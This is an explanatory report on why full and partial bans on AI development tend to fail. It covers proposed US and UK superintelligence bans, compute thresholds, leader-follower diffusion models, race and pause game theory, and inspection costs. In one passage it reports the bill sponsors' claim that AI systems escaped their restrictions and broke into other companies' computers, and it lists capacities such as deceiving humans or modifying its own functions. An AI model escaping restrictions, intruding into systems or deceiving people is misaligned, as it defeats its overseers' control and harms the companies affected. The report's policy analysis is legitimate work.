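# Why full and partial bans on AI development tend to fail

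## What would count as a ban on AI development, and what has been proposed?

A ban on AI development is a rule that forbids some people or organisations from building, training or releasing certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Few people propose banning all AI. Most proposals target frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and the laws and proposals that name it define it differently. Supporters of a ban fear that humans could lose control of such systems, or that someone could use them to kill very large numbers of people. Opponents doubt that a ban would hold, or expect it to do more harm than good.

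No government has yet tried a broad ban on AI development, so the claim that such bans tend to fail rests on theory and on comparisons with narrower measures and other technologies. The evidence from those comparisons is mixed, since some bans on weapons and dangerous research have held.

### Kinds of ban

Bans on AI development differ in who they apply to. A company can choose not to build a system, or not to release one it has built. A town can refuse permission for a data centre, a warehouse of specialised chips where companies train and run their models. A country can pass laws that apply to everyone on its territory, and a coalition of countries can deny chips to states outside it. A treaty could in principle cover the world, but it would not bind states that declined to join.

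Bans also differ in what they prohibit. If a ban on training works, the model is never created. A ban on deployment, meaning release to customers or the public, leaves the model on the developer's machines, where staff can still use it and thieves can steal it. Bans on particular uses are narrower still. EU law, for instance, prohibits social scoring by AI but does not forbid training the underlying models.

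Other bans target inputs such as chips, electricity and buildings. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Under the clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, only a later law expressly ending the moratorium could lift it. Inputs have the advantage of being large and hard to hide, but the same buildings and chips serve many purposes that nobody wants to stop.

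In this report, a comprehensive ban is a prohibition on a defined kind of AI that is meant to apply to every developer in the world. A partial ban applies only to some developers, places, inputs or uses. The distinction depends on a ban's reach rather than its severity, so a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence would be comprehensive even if it left every existing AI product alone, and one country's ban on all machine learning would be partial. Either kind can be permanent or can be a moratorium or pause, which ends on a set date or when some condition is met.

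### Training compute

Legislators who want to stop the training of powerful models need a limit that a company can identify before exceeding it. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, so legislators often base the limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Training means feeding it text in small pieces called tokens and correcting the numbers as it goes. A common rule of thumb puts the work at about six operations for each parameter and each token. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens:

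6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

If a good AI chip from 2023 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is a reasonable figure, ten thousand of them would pass 10^25 operations on day 29 and finish the job in about 104 days.

The main American bill to ban superintelligence sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, so it would count the invented model as advanced AI. An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), set the threshold for an advanced system at more than 10^26 operations, and the same model would fall well short of it.

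Compute is attractive as a legal test because developers can estimate it in advance, and large training runs need chips and power on a scale that inspectors can look for. But it measures effort rather than ability. As training methods improve, a given level of ability takes fewer operations, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models. Developers can also get much better results by letting a finished model compute for longer over each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. The House version of the superintelligence bill would have a cabinet secretary adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. It is unclear whether yearly adjustments could keep up.

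### Five ways to fail

Whether a ban has failed depends on its aim. A town that turns away a data centre has succeeded if all it wanted was a quiet neighbourhood. The bans that matter most to the argument aim to prevent, or at least delay, the building of a dangerous kind of AI anywhere. A ban with that aim can fail in five ways.

1. Nobody adopts it. The proposal never becomes a law, a treaty or a company's policy.
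2. It binds too few. Everyone under the ban obeys, and the work carries on elsewhere. Leakage is the share of the banned activity that moves to actors or places the ban does not reach.
3. Developers evade it. They continue in secret, or they redesign their work to fall just outside the legal definition. When a party to an agreement carries on while others refrain, openly or in secret, that is defection, and verification is the means by which the parties check on one another.
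4. It lapses. A deadline passes, a new government repeals the law, or a company under commercial pressure drops its promise.
5. It makes matters worse. The most careful developers might stop and leave the lead to the least careful. Or chips and better algorithms might pile up unused during a pause, an accumulation known as overhang, and allow a sudden jump when it ends.

One failure often leads to another. Evasion leads to lapse, for example, because a state that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to leave the agreement. The remedies also conflict. Narrowing a bill to win votes makes it more likely to pass, but it may then bind too few developers to matter. If a ban is strict enough to stop evasion, fewer states will be willing to sign it.

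### From open letters to bills

Public demands for a halt began with a request to companies. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. Sanders's staff quoted the letter in their summary of the data-centre bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to pause quickly. On paper, the letter addressed the second and third kinds of failure, but it suffered the first, as six months passed without the pause.

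The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The bill text in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* cites both this statement and the 2023 letter. The letter would have paused work on the next generation of an existing product for a fixed minimum period, whereas the Statement left existing products alone and had no end date. The proposed prohibition is still a moratorium in the strict sense because the Statement names the conditions for lifting it, though a sceptic may ask who would certify that either condition had been met.

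A third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. It called for the tools to slow AI development rather than for a pause, so people could sign it without believing that the time to slow down had come. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has taken a related position in essays on pacing. Campaigners for a full stop have instead drafted a treaty to halt superintelligence.

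By September 2026, the demand for a ban had reached two legislatures. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI on 8 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published the same day, attributed both his bill and the American one to growing fear that powerful systems would escape human control. The British bill would bind developers in Britain, but most leading developers are elsewhere. The American bill would bind many of the companies at the frontier, so its details matter more.

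### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors cited recent incidents in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their restrictions and broken into other companies' computers, and argued that these companies had earlier promised to stop in such circumstances.

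The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that meets either of two tests. The first test compares the system with people. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording had changed by the time the bill was introduced. The press release, reprinted as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

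This small change in wording determines whether the ban covers a hypothetical machine or one already on sale. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which generally means AI that equals human reasoning. A ban on AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks would have invited the argument that Astra was already illegal. The later wording covers only AI that surpasses humans in most domains. It does not specify whether the comparison is with average adults or the best specialists, which could change by years when the ban would begin to apply to new systems.

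The second definition is based on the harm a system could do, not on its general intelligence. It covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. It applies regardless of what the developer intended.

Both definitions describe a finished system, so a company could train a model in good faith, test it, and discover that it had already committed the offence. Sanders and Casar deal with this by adding prohibitions that apply earlier. One covers what they call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. The list makes the ban easier to apply in time, but also much wider than its title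 suggests, since existing chatbots have a capacity to deceive, on a loose reading. The ban's scope would depend largely on how officials interpreted the list.

The other early barrier is the pause, which would apply to advanced AI systems, defined by a compute threshold of 10^25 or more training operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the bill and its official summary, reports that the pause would start immediately. While it lasted, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning adapts a finished model through a short round of further training) or deploy one that was still unreleased. Taken literally, the ban on modification would stop safety repairs as well as upgrades.

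The pause has no fixed end date and would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. After that, as Stan explains, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would submit their plans before development and obtain final approval before release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be altered, disabled or removed from the internet.

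Tying the pause to a condition keeps it from expiring before the rules are in place, but it gives the executive a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. A president who disliked the pause could staff the department quickly and issue lenient rules, while one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty. The bill in effect combines a permanent ban with a moratorium, and the moratorium is the part that would restrict existing companies from the first day.

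Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. The prison terms could apply both to company decision-makers and to people acting without a company. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, and could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that dissolves a company and cancels its charter. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing penalties for the unlawful development of nuclear weapons. Such penalties would deter most firms under American jurisdiction, but they could not be enforced against a laboratory abroad.

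To stop foreign developers from building superintelligence, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies, and use export controls and similar measures. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. The domestic pause would not wait for any of these steps, so the bill would begin as a partial ban, with a comprehensive one as its goal. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

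### The politics of the bill

The bill has supporters inside the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, both endorsed it, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). People in both parties are alarmed about AI. A week before introducing the bill, Sanders attended a conference on the subject with Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But people who share this alarm disagree about the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

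The administration rejects the idea outright. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he called the technology a race with China that the United States was winning and would keep winning. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, and the bill's charters and approvals would be that kind of licensing. The White House prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump hosted executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia as they signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord specifies no penalties for companies that break it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*.

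That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* includes the text. The order does not change any statute, though it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. The phrase can now mean an ordinary chatbot in an agency's document, while in the Sanders bill it means a machine that surpasses people in most domains or could overpower them. A count of American policies "on superintelligence" is useful only if it separates these two meanings.

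Both versions of the bill are still in committee, the Senate's in Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House's in Oversight and Government Reform. The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, where members have struggled to agree on far milder rules. If it has not passed when this Congress ends at the start of January 2027, it will expire, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it in the Congress that follows the November 2026 midterms.

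Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives in Congress want the issue to be a priority there and for Democrats with presidential ambitions. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped to introduce the House bill, has called for a pause and a ban to head the party's agenda "on day 1". A friendlier Congress could bring the bill to a vote, but Trump could veto it until January 2029, and an override takes two thirds of both houses.

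## Why does it matter if one developer carries on?

If the Sanders bill became law, it would stop developers in the United States and leave those elsewhere free to continue. How much such a ban achieves depends first on how far the unrestricted developers are behind the ones it stops.

Suppose that developer A leads the field, B is 3 months behind A, and C is 9 months behind A. If A stops today, B reaches A's present level in 3 months and then moves past it. As long as B keeps to its present speed, each later level arrives about 3 months later than it would have if A had continued. If A and B both stop, the delay is about 9 months. The two gaps don't add up to 12 months because C is already working during the 3 months B would have needed to catch up with A.

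So the delay depends on the best developer left out of the ban, and the number of developers who stop is a poor guide to its length. If two of the three stop, there is no delay when A continues, a 3-month delay when B continues, and a 9-month delay when C continues. A ban covering nineteen out of twenty developers would achieve very little if the twentieth was in second place.

B may need less than 3 months to close the gap. When A stops, its engineers, customers and investors have a reason to go to B, and the extra money and staff could speed up B's work.

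### Followers that learn from the leader

There is also reason to expect a longer delay, because followers depend on the leader. They read its papers, hire its staff, copy or steal its algorithms, and train their own models on the output of its models, a practice called distillation. Once the leader stops, they gradually run out of things to copy.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months. But the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

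Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model around this idea. It has a leader and a follower, and it measures the capability of each on a scale that starts at 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's speed has two parts:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

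The second part is diffusion, the knowledge that spreads from the leader to the follower. The constant δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6% in Gan's main example. While the leader is far ahead, the follower has a lot to learn and moves quickly. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap closes, until the follower has only its own research to rely on.

In a simplified version, where the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a and the gap at the moment of the halt is G, the follower catches up after

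T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

A 6-month lag can take 12 months to close, as an example with round numbers shows. One unit of capability is a month of the leader's progress before the halt. The follower starts 6 units behind and has also been covering 1 unit a month, with 80% of that speed coming from diffusion and 20% from its own research. In the first weeks after the halt, it still covers nearly 1 unit a month. When it has closed half the gap, diffusion has halved too, so the follower's speed has dropped to 0.6 units a month. Close to the leader's level, it is down to about 0.2. The first 3 units take a little under 4 months and the last 3 take more than 8.

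Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimates of a 6-month lag and a 12-month catch-up to the amount of diffusion they imply, which was 81% of the follower's initial progress. His model therefore shows what would have to be true for the 12-month estimate to be right, but doesn't confirm it. In the simplified version, a 12-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is 4 months and 58% if it is 8. Nobody has measured the share directly. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in 6 months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4.

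Once the follower has passed the halted leader, it has nobody to copy. In Gan's example, its own research then runs at about 13% of the pace the leader could manage at the same level. If real followers were like this, stopping the leader would slow the whole field for years, and subtracting lags would badly understate the effect of a partial ban. But the example requires a very weak follower, whose own research, by Gan's calculation, achieves only what the leader could with 1.7% of its computing power. Gan also fixes the growth of computing power in advance, whereas a government that unexpectedly found its companies in front might well spend more to keep them there.

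A country that paused and used the time to improve its security might even end up with a longer lead at the capability levels that matter most. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a capable state, so a breakthrough in California could reach China soon afterwards. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the time to catch up from 12 months to 14.9.

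### Limits at home while a rival races

A government might accept a shorter lead if its own companies became safer in return. Gan simulated whether the world would become safer too.

In Gan's simulations, development at full speed takes the leader from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Every month carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The chance rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety research accumulates. Gan set the total chance at 75% for a leader racing with no rival, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If a follower races too, the chance that either developer causes a catastrophe is 80%.

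He then limited the leader in several ways while the follower kept racing. One rule capped the monthly risk, forcing the leader to slow down whenever the danger reached the cap. This cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% for the leader considered alone, but raised it from 80% to 97% for the world. Another rule let researchers use only models that were already some months old, so the newest AI could not help build its successor. This cut the chance to 68% for the leader alone, but raised it to 87% for the world.

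The reversal happens because both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower, which learns about safety at half the leader's rate, time to nearly catch up in capability. The world therefore spends longer with two very capable and poorly understood systems.

Other domestic limits did much better. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowered the global figure from 80% to 29%. A rule that held capability research to 5% of computing power throughout and gave 25% to safety brought it to 41%. On Gan's numbers, domestic limits can help a great deal if they come early, but the follower overtakes if the pause lasts beyond month 12.

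The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would rather save the slowdown for the later stages, when haste is riskiest and advanced AI can help with safety research. But its forecasters concede that spending more time at lower capability levels might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models, which is close to what Gan assumes.

The encouraging results also depend on Gan's main simulations ending when either country reaches the top of the scale, as if the winner could then make the loser's programme harmless. When he let the follower continue to the top as well, the early 12-month pause reduced the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. A year's pause by the leader achieves very little if someone else later builds the same dangerous system and nobody can stop it.

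### A game for two countries

In those simulations, the follower races no matter what the leader does. A real government would watch its rival and might stop if the rival stopped. Game theory is the usual tool for studying such choices, and a small example shows how much they depend on the size of the danger.

In this example with invented payoffs, two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or stop. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets 0. If both race, the outcome is worth 5 to each because either might win. If both stop, each gets 4. Any race, whether by one country or both, carries a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with −20 instead. A country that races alone can therefore expect 10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p, or 10 − 30p. If both race, each can expect 5 − 25p.

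| What one country can expect | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the other stops | 9.4 | 7 | 1 |
| Both race | 4.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Both stop | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It stops and the other races | −0.4 | −2 | −6 |

When p is below 0.04, both countries race and neither would want a ban, since racing together is worth more to them than stopping together.

When p is between 0.04 and 0.2, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.1, if the other country stops, a country gets 7 by racing and 4 by stopping. If the other races, it gets 2.5 by racing and −2 by stopping. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2.5 when each could have had 4 if both had stopped. A promise to stop doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

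When p is above 0.2, a country no longer gains by cheating if the other stops. At p = 0.3, a country that expects the other to stop gets 4 by stopping and only 1 by racing. But if it expects the other to race, it should still race, because stopping alone wouldn't reduce the danger and would give up the chance of winning. The game now has two stable outcomes, both stopping and both racing, and the countries reach the better one only if they trust each other enough. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they doubt their companions.

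How much a country needs to trust the other to stop depends on p. At p = 0.3, stopping is the better choice if it thinks the other is at least 54% likely to stop. At p = 0.21, it would need to be at least 93% sure. An agreement becomes possible in principle once p passes 0.2, but just above that threshold a slight suspicion would be enough to restart the race.

Both results depend on the assumption that a second country racing adds no further danger. If the chance of catastrophe were 30% with one country racing and 45% with two, a country whose rival raced would do slightly better by stopping (−6) than by racing too (−6.25).

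People in the industry usually describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had written that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the phrase to their companies. A company that stops alone suffers in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would suffer in a stag hunt too. The two games differ in what the company would do if it knew that everyone else was going to stop.

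An essay of August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works through a game much like the one above. If a country regards a world without superintelligence as neither gain nor loss, the switch from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt comes at a chance of catastrophe equal to

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of catastrophe).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the switch comes at 10%. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence can't work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb and keep it in reserve, but those who fear AI think that building a superintelligence amounts to using it, so anyone who holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, that is right only for someone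 who thinks a catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. A few people might think so. One reader of the essay remarked that for an individual ruler, a quick superintelligence could mean living more or less for ever instead of dying of old age.

The formula does not include how bad losing is, so fear of defeat cannot by itself turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean that each country needs more trust in the other. Suppose that losing in the invented game was worth -10 instead of 0, which would make racing together worth 0 on average. The game would still change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at p = 0.2, but at p = 0.3 each country would have to be 70% sure that the other would cooperate, up from 54%.

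Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see a problem of trust. They start from the beliefs that lead Americans to favour a race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If those beliefs are true, they argue, racing raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and endangers liberal democracy. On this view, a country that believed its own case for racing would have good reason to prefer an agreement.

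### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Older models of the race were gloomier, partly because of how they scored a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Care costs speed, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins, and the care it took is the probability that its AI turns out to be safe. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each team settles on

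care = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams and μ measures how far skill matters more than risk-taking. The remaining term, e, is enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

With e and μ both at 1, five teams would each choose a care level of 0.2, for an 80% chance of disaster. Two teams would each choose 0.5, for a 50% chance. A ban that removed three of the five would therefore reduce the danger even though the race continued, a benefit that adding up lags would miss. But the teams in the model are alike on average, so the result is weak evidence about a ban that removes the most careful ones. If the same two teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind takes less care to stay ahead.

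In their model, Armstrong and his co-authors gave a disaster the value 0, the same as losing to the most hated rival. A team facing such a rival has nothing to lose by taking risks. The teams also cannot agree to abandon the project.

The same is true in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND. In its model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them always succeeds, so a ban that works is not a possible outcome. The countries accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents a later RAND model, likewise found that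 adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask more directly when a state would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. Two states each race or pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built, a figure the researchers base on surveys of experts. A pause costs speed and removes that risk entirely. The result then depends on four quantities:

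- the gap in capability between the two states
- the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything
- the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, which makes the stronger state less sure of winning
- the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1.

The model's formulas give two turning points for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1). If the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, as in the stag hunt. Above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the turning points to about 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9. If losing control means human extinction,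 the harm would easily exceed 1.6 times the value of a safe victory.

The outcome changes when one state is ahead. Suppose its lead is large enough that it wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. The leader will now match a pause however small the cost of losing control, but the follower won't do so until that cost reaches about 3.6. In part of the range below that figure, the leader pauses while the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Opponents of a one-country ban have this situation in mind, and it arises here with both states acting rationally.

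Under a "moratorium" in the model, both states pause, but one of them still builds superintelligence safely. The states are therefore choosing between a dangerous race and a slow, perfectly safe one. A permanent ban would give up the prize altogether, and a real pause might end with some of the danger still there. Either change would make stopping less attractive than it looks in the model's figures.

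The researchers also argue that governments now take the harm that losing control would cause more seriously. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in 2023, and President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. But scientists and voters can become more concerned without changing a particular government's calculation. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. The researchers themselves say that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium, and they expect that more competitors would reduce it further.

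Some opponents of a pause believe racing is the better choice however dangerous superintelligence may be. They argue that rivals normally keep agreements because each can punish the other later for breaking them, but the first to build superintelligence may be able to end the competition for good, so it need not fear punishment. A developer could also take the decisive step in secret, inside research that looks harmless. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length, similarly expected any arms-control arrangement in a tight race to be extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy.

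These are serious reasons to doubt that an agreement would last, but they do not show that racing is always better. Punishment is necessary only when a country would gain by cheating. In the invented game, a country would not gain by cheating when p is above 0.2, because it would risk a catastrophe that it could avoid by keeping the agreement. Secrecy still matters in that case because a country may wrongly suspect the other of cheating and race in response.

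Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret favors racing only if a country has already ruled out a high chance of catastrophe. Supporters of racing recommend this rule when nobody can say how likely catastrophe or cheating is. Regret here is the difference between what a country gets and the best it could have got. They conclude that a country should race, because nothing would be worse than pausing and losing everything. In the invented game, however, the regret from stopping is at most 6 points, while the regret from racing can reach 30p − 6, where p is the chance of catastrophe. The regret from racing can therefore exceed 6 when p is above 0.4, so by the same rule, a country that thinks p might be that high should stop.

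### How long a mutual pause could last

The games so far don't include time, but a pause between rivals has to last month after month while each wonders whether the other is cheating. In the second half of his paper, Gan asks how long both countries would keep preferring the pause.

In his simulations, a mutual pause is hardly safer than a one-sided one during the first year. The chance of catastrophe is 27% if both countries pause for 12 months and 29% if only the leader does. But two countries pausing together can continue the pause for longer. After 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to reach the top level of AI capability can end the danger from the other, and 79% if it can't.

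Gan assigned payoffs to test whether the countries would keep to such a pause. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one advances in secret and isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the one that complied gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both would race.

Inspections change the odds. Let m be the number of times a month, on average, that inspectors would discover a secret programme. Let w be the number of months during which a discovery still leaves time to respond. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught ends up in an ordinary race worth 1.0, because the other country restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

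m × w ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383,

where 2.2 is what a successful cheat gains over racing and 1.5 is what honest cooperation gains over it.

But inspections cost money, and Gan sets each country's cost at 27 × m. Since the pause is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that level of monitoring, the pause can hold only if w, the time a country has to respond to cheating, is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures.

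At the start of the pause, a follower that broke the agreement would need 12 months to catch the leader, which is plenty of time. The gap in capability stays the same while both comply, but Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. This is the overhang that critics of pauses worry about, because a secret programme that begins later has more computing power and closes the same gap sooner.

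| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost of inspections passes 1.5 at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the inspections would cost each country more than the pause was worth, so both would refuse to pay. Gan's title refers to this deadline, after which neither country would want to continue the agreement even if both had obeyed it perfectly.

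His calibration is illustrative. He did not estimate the payoffs or the cost of monitoring from evidence, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Modest changes to the assumptions shift that date considerably. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause remains supportable until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the pause cannot begin. The pause is supportable only until month 10.9 if restarting after a discovery takes two months longer, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. An agreement that also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research would last until month 25.5.

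A pause is hardest to achieve between similar rivals. A follower that is 6 months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. That is less than the 6.89 months the pause requires, so no agreement can start at the original cost of monitoring, though one can at half that cost. If the rivals are also equal in capability, whichever one secretly advances takes the lead immediately, and a pause works only if a small lead isn't enough to decide the contest.

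Gan also ran the game with the catastrophe risks from his own simulations, which are much higher than the ones he had assumed for the payoffs. At those risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart, and a follower that knew this would not fear being caught. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. With a lower risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but the countries gain less from pausing and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The verified pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China, is supposed to last five years.

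## What happens when a company refuses or holds back?

Several developers have tried to restrain themselves without a treaty or law requiring it. Some refused to serve a particular customer or use but kept building the technology. Others delayed training or releasing a model. Because their rivals were free to continue, these episodes are small real-world trials of the partial bans that Gan and others have modelled.

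### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven to develop software that could identify vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the image recognition. In April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract expire in March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

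The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft supplied parts of it. Maven grew from a labelling tool into a system that combines data from many sensors and helps officers choose targets. American forces used it to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Google's executives had told their staff that the original contract was worth $9 million. Palantir won a Maven contract in 2024 worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion in 2025.

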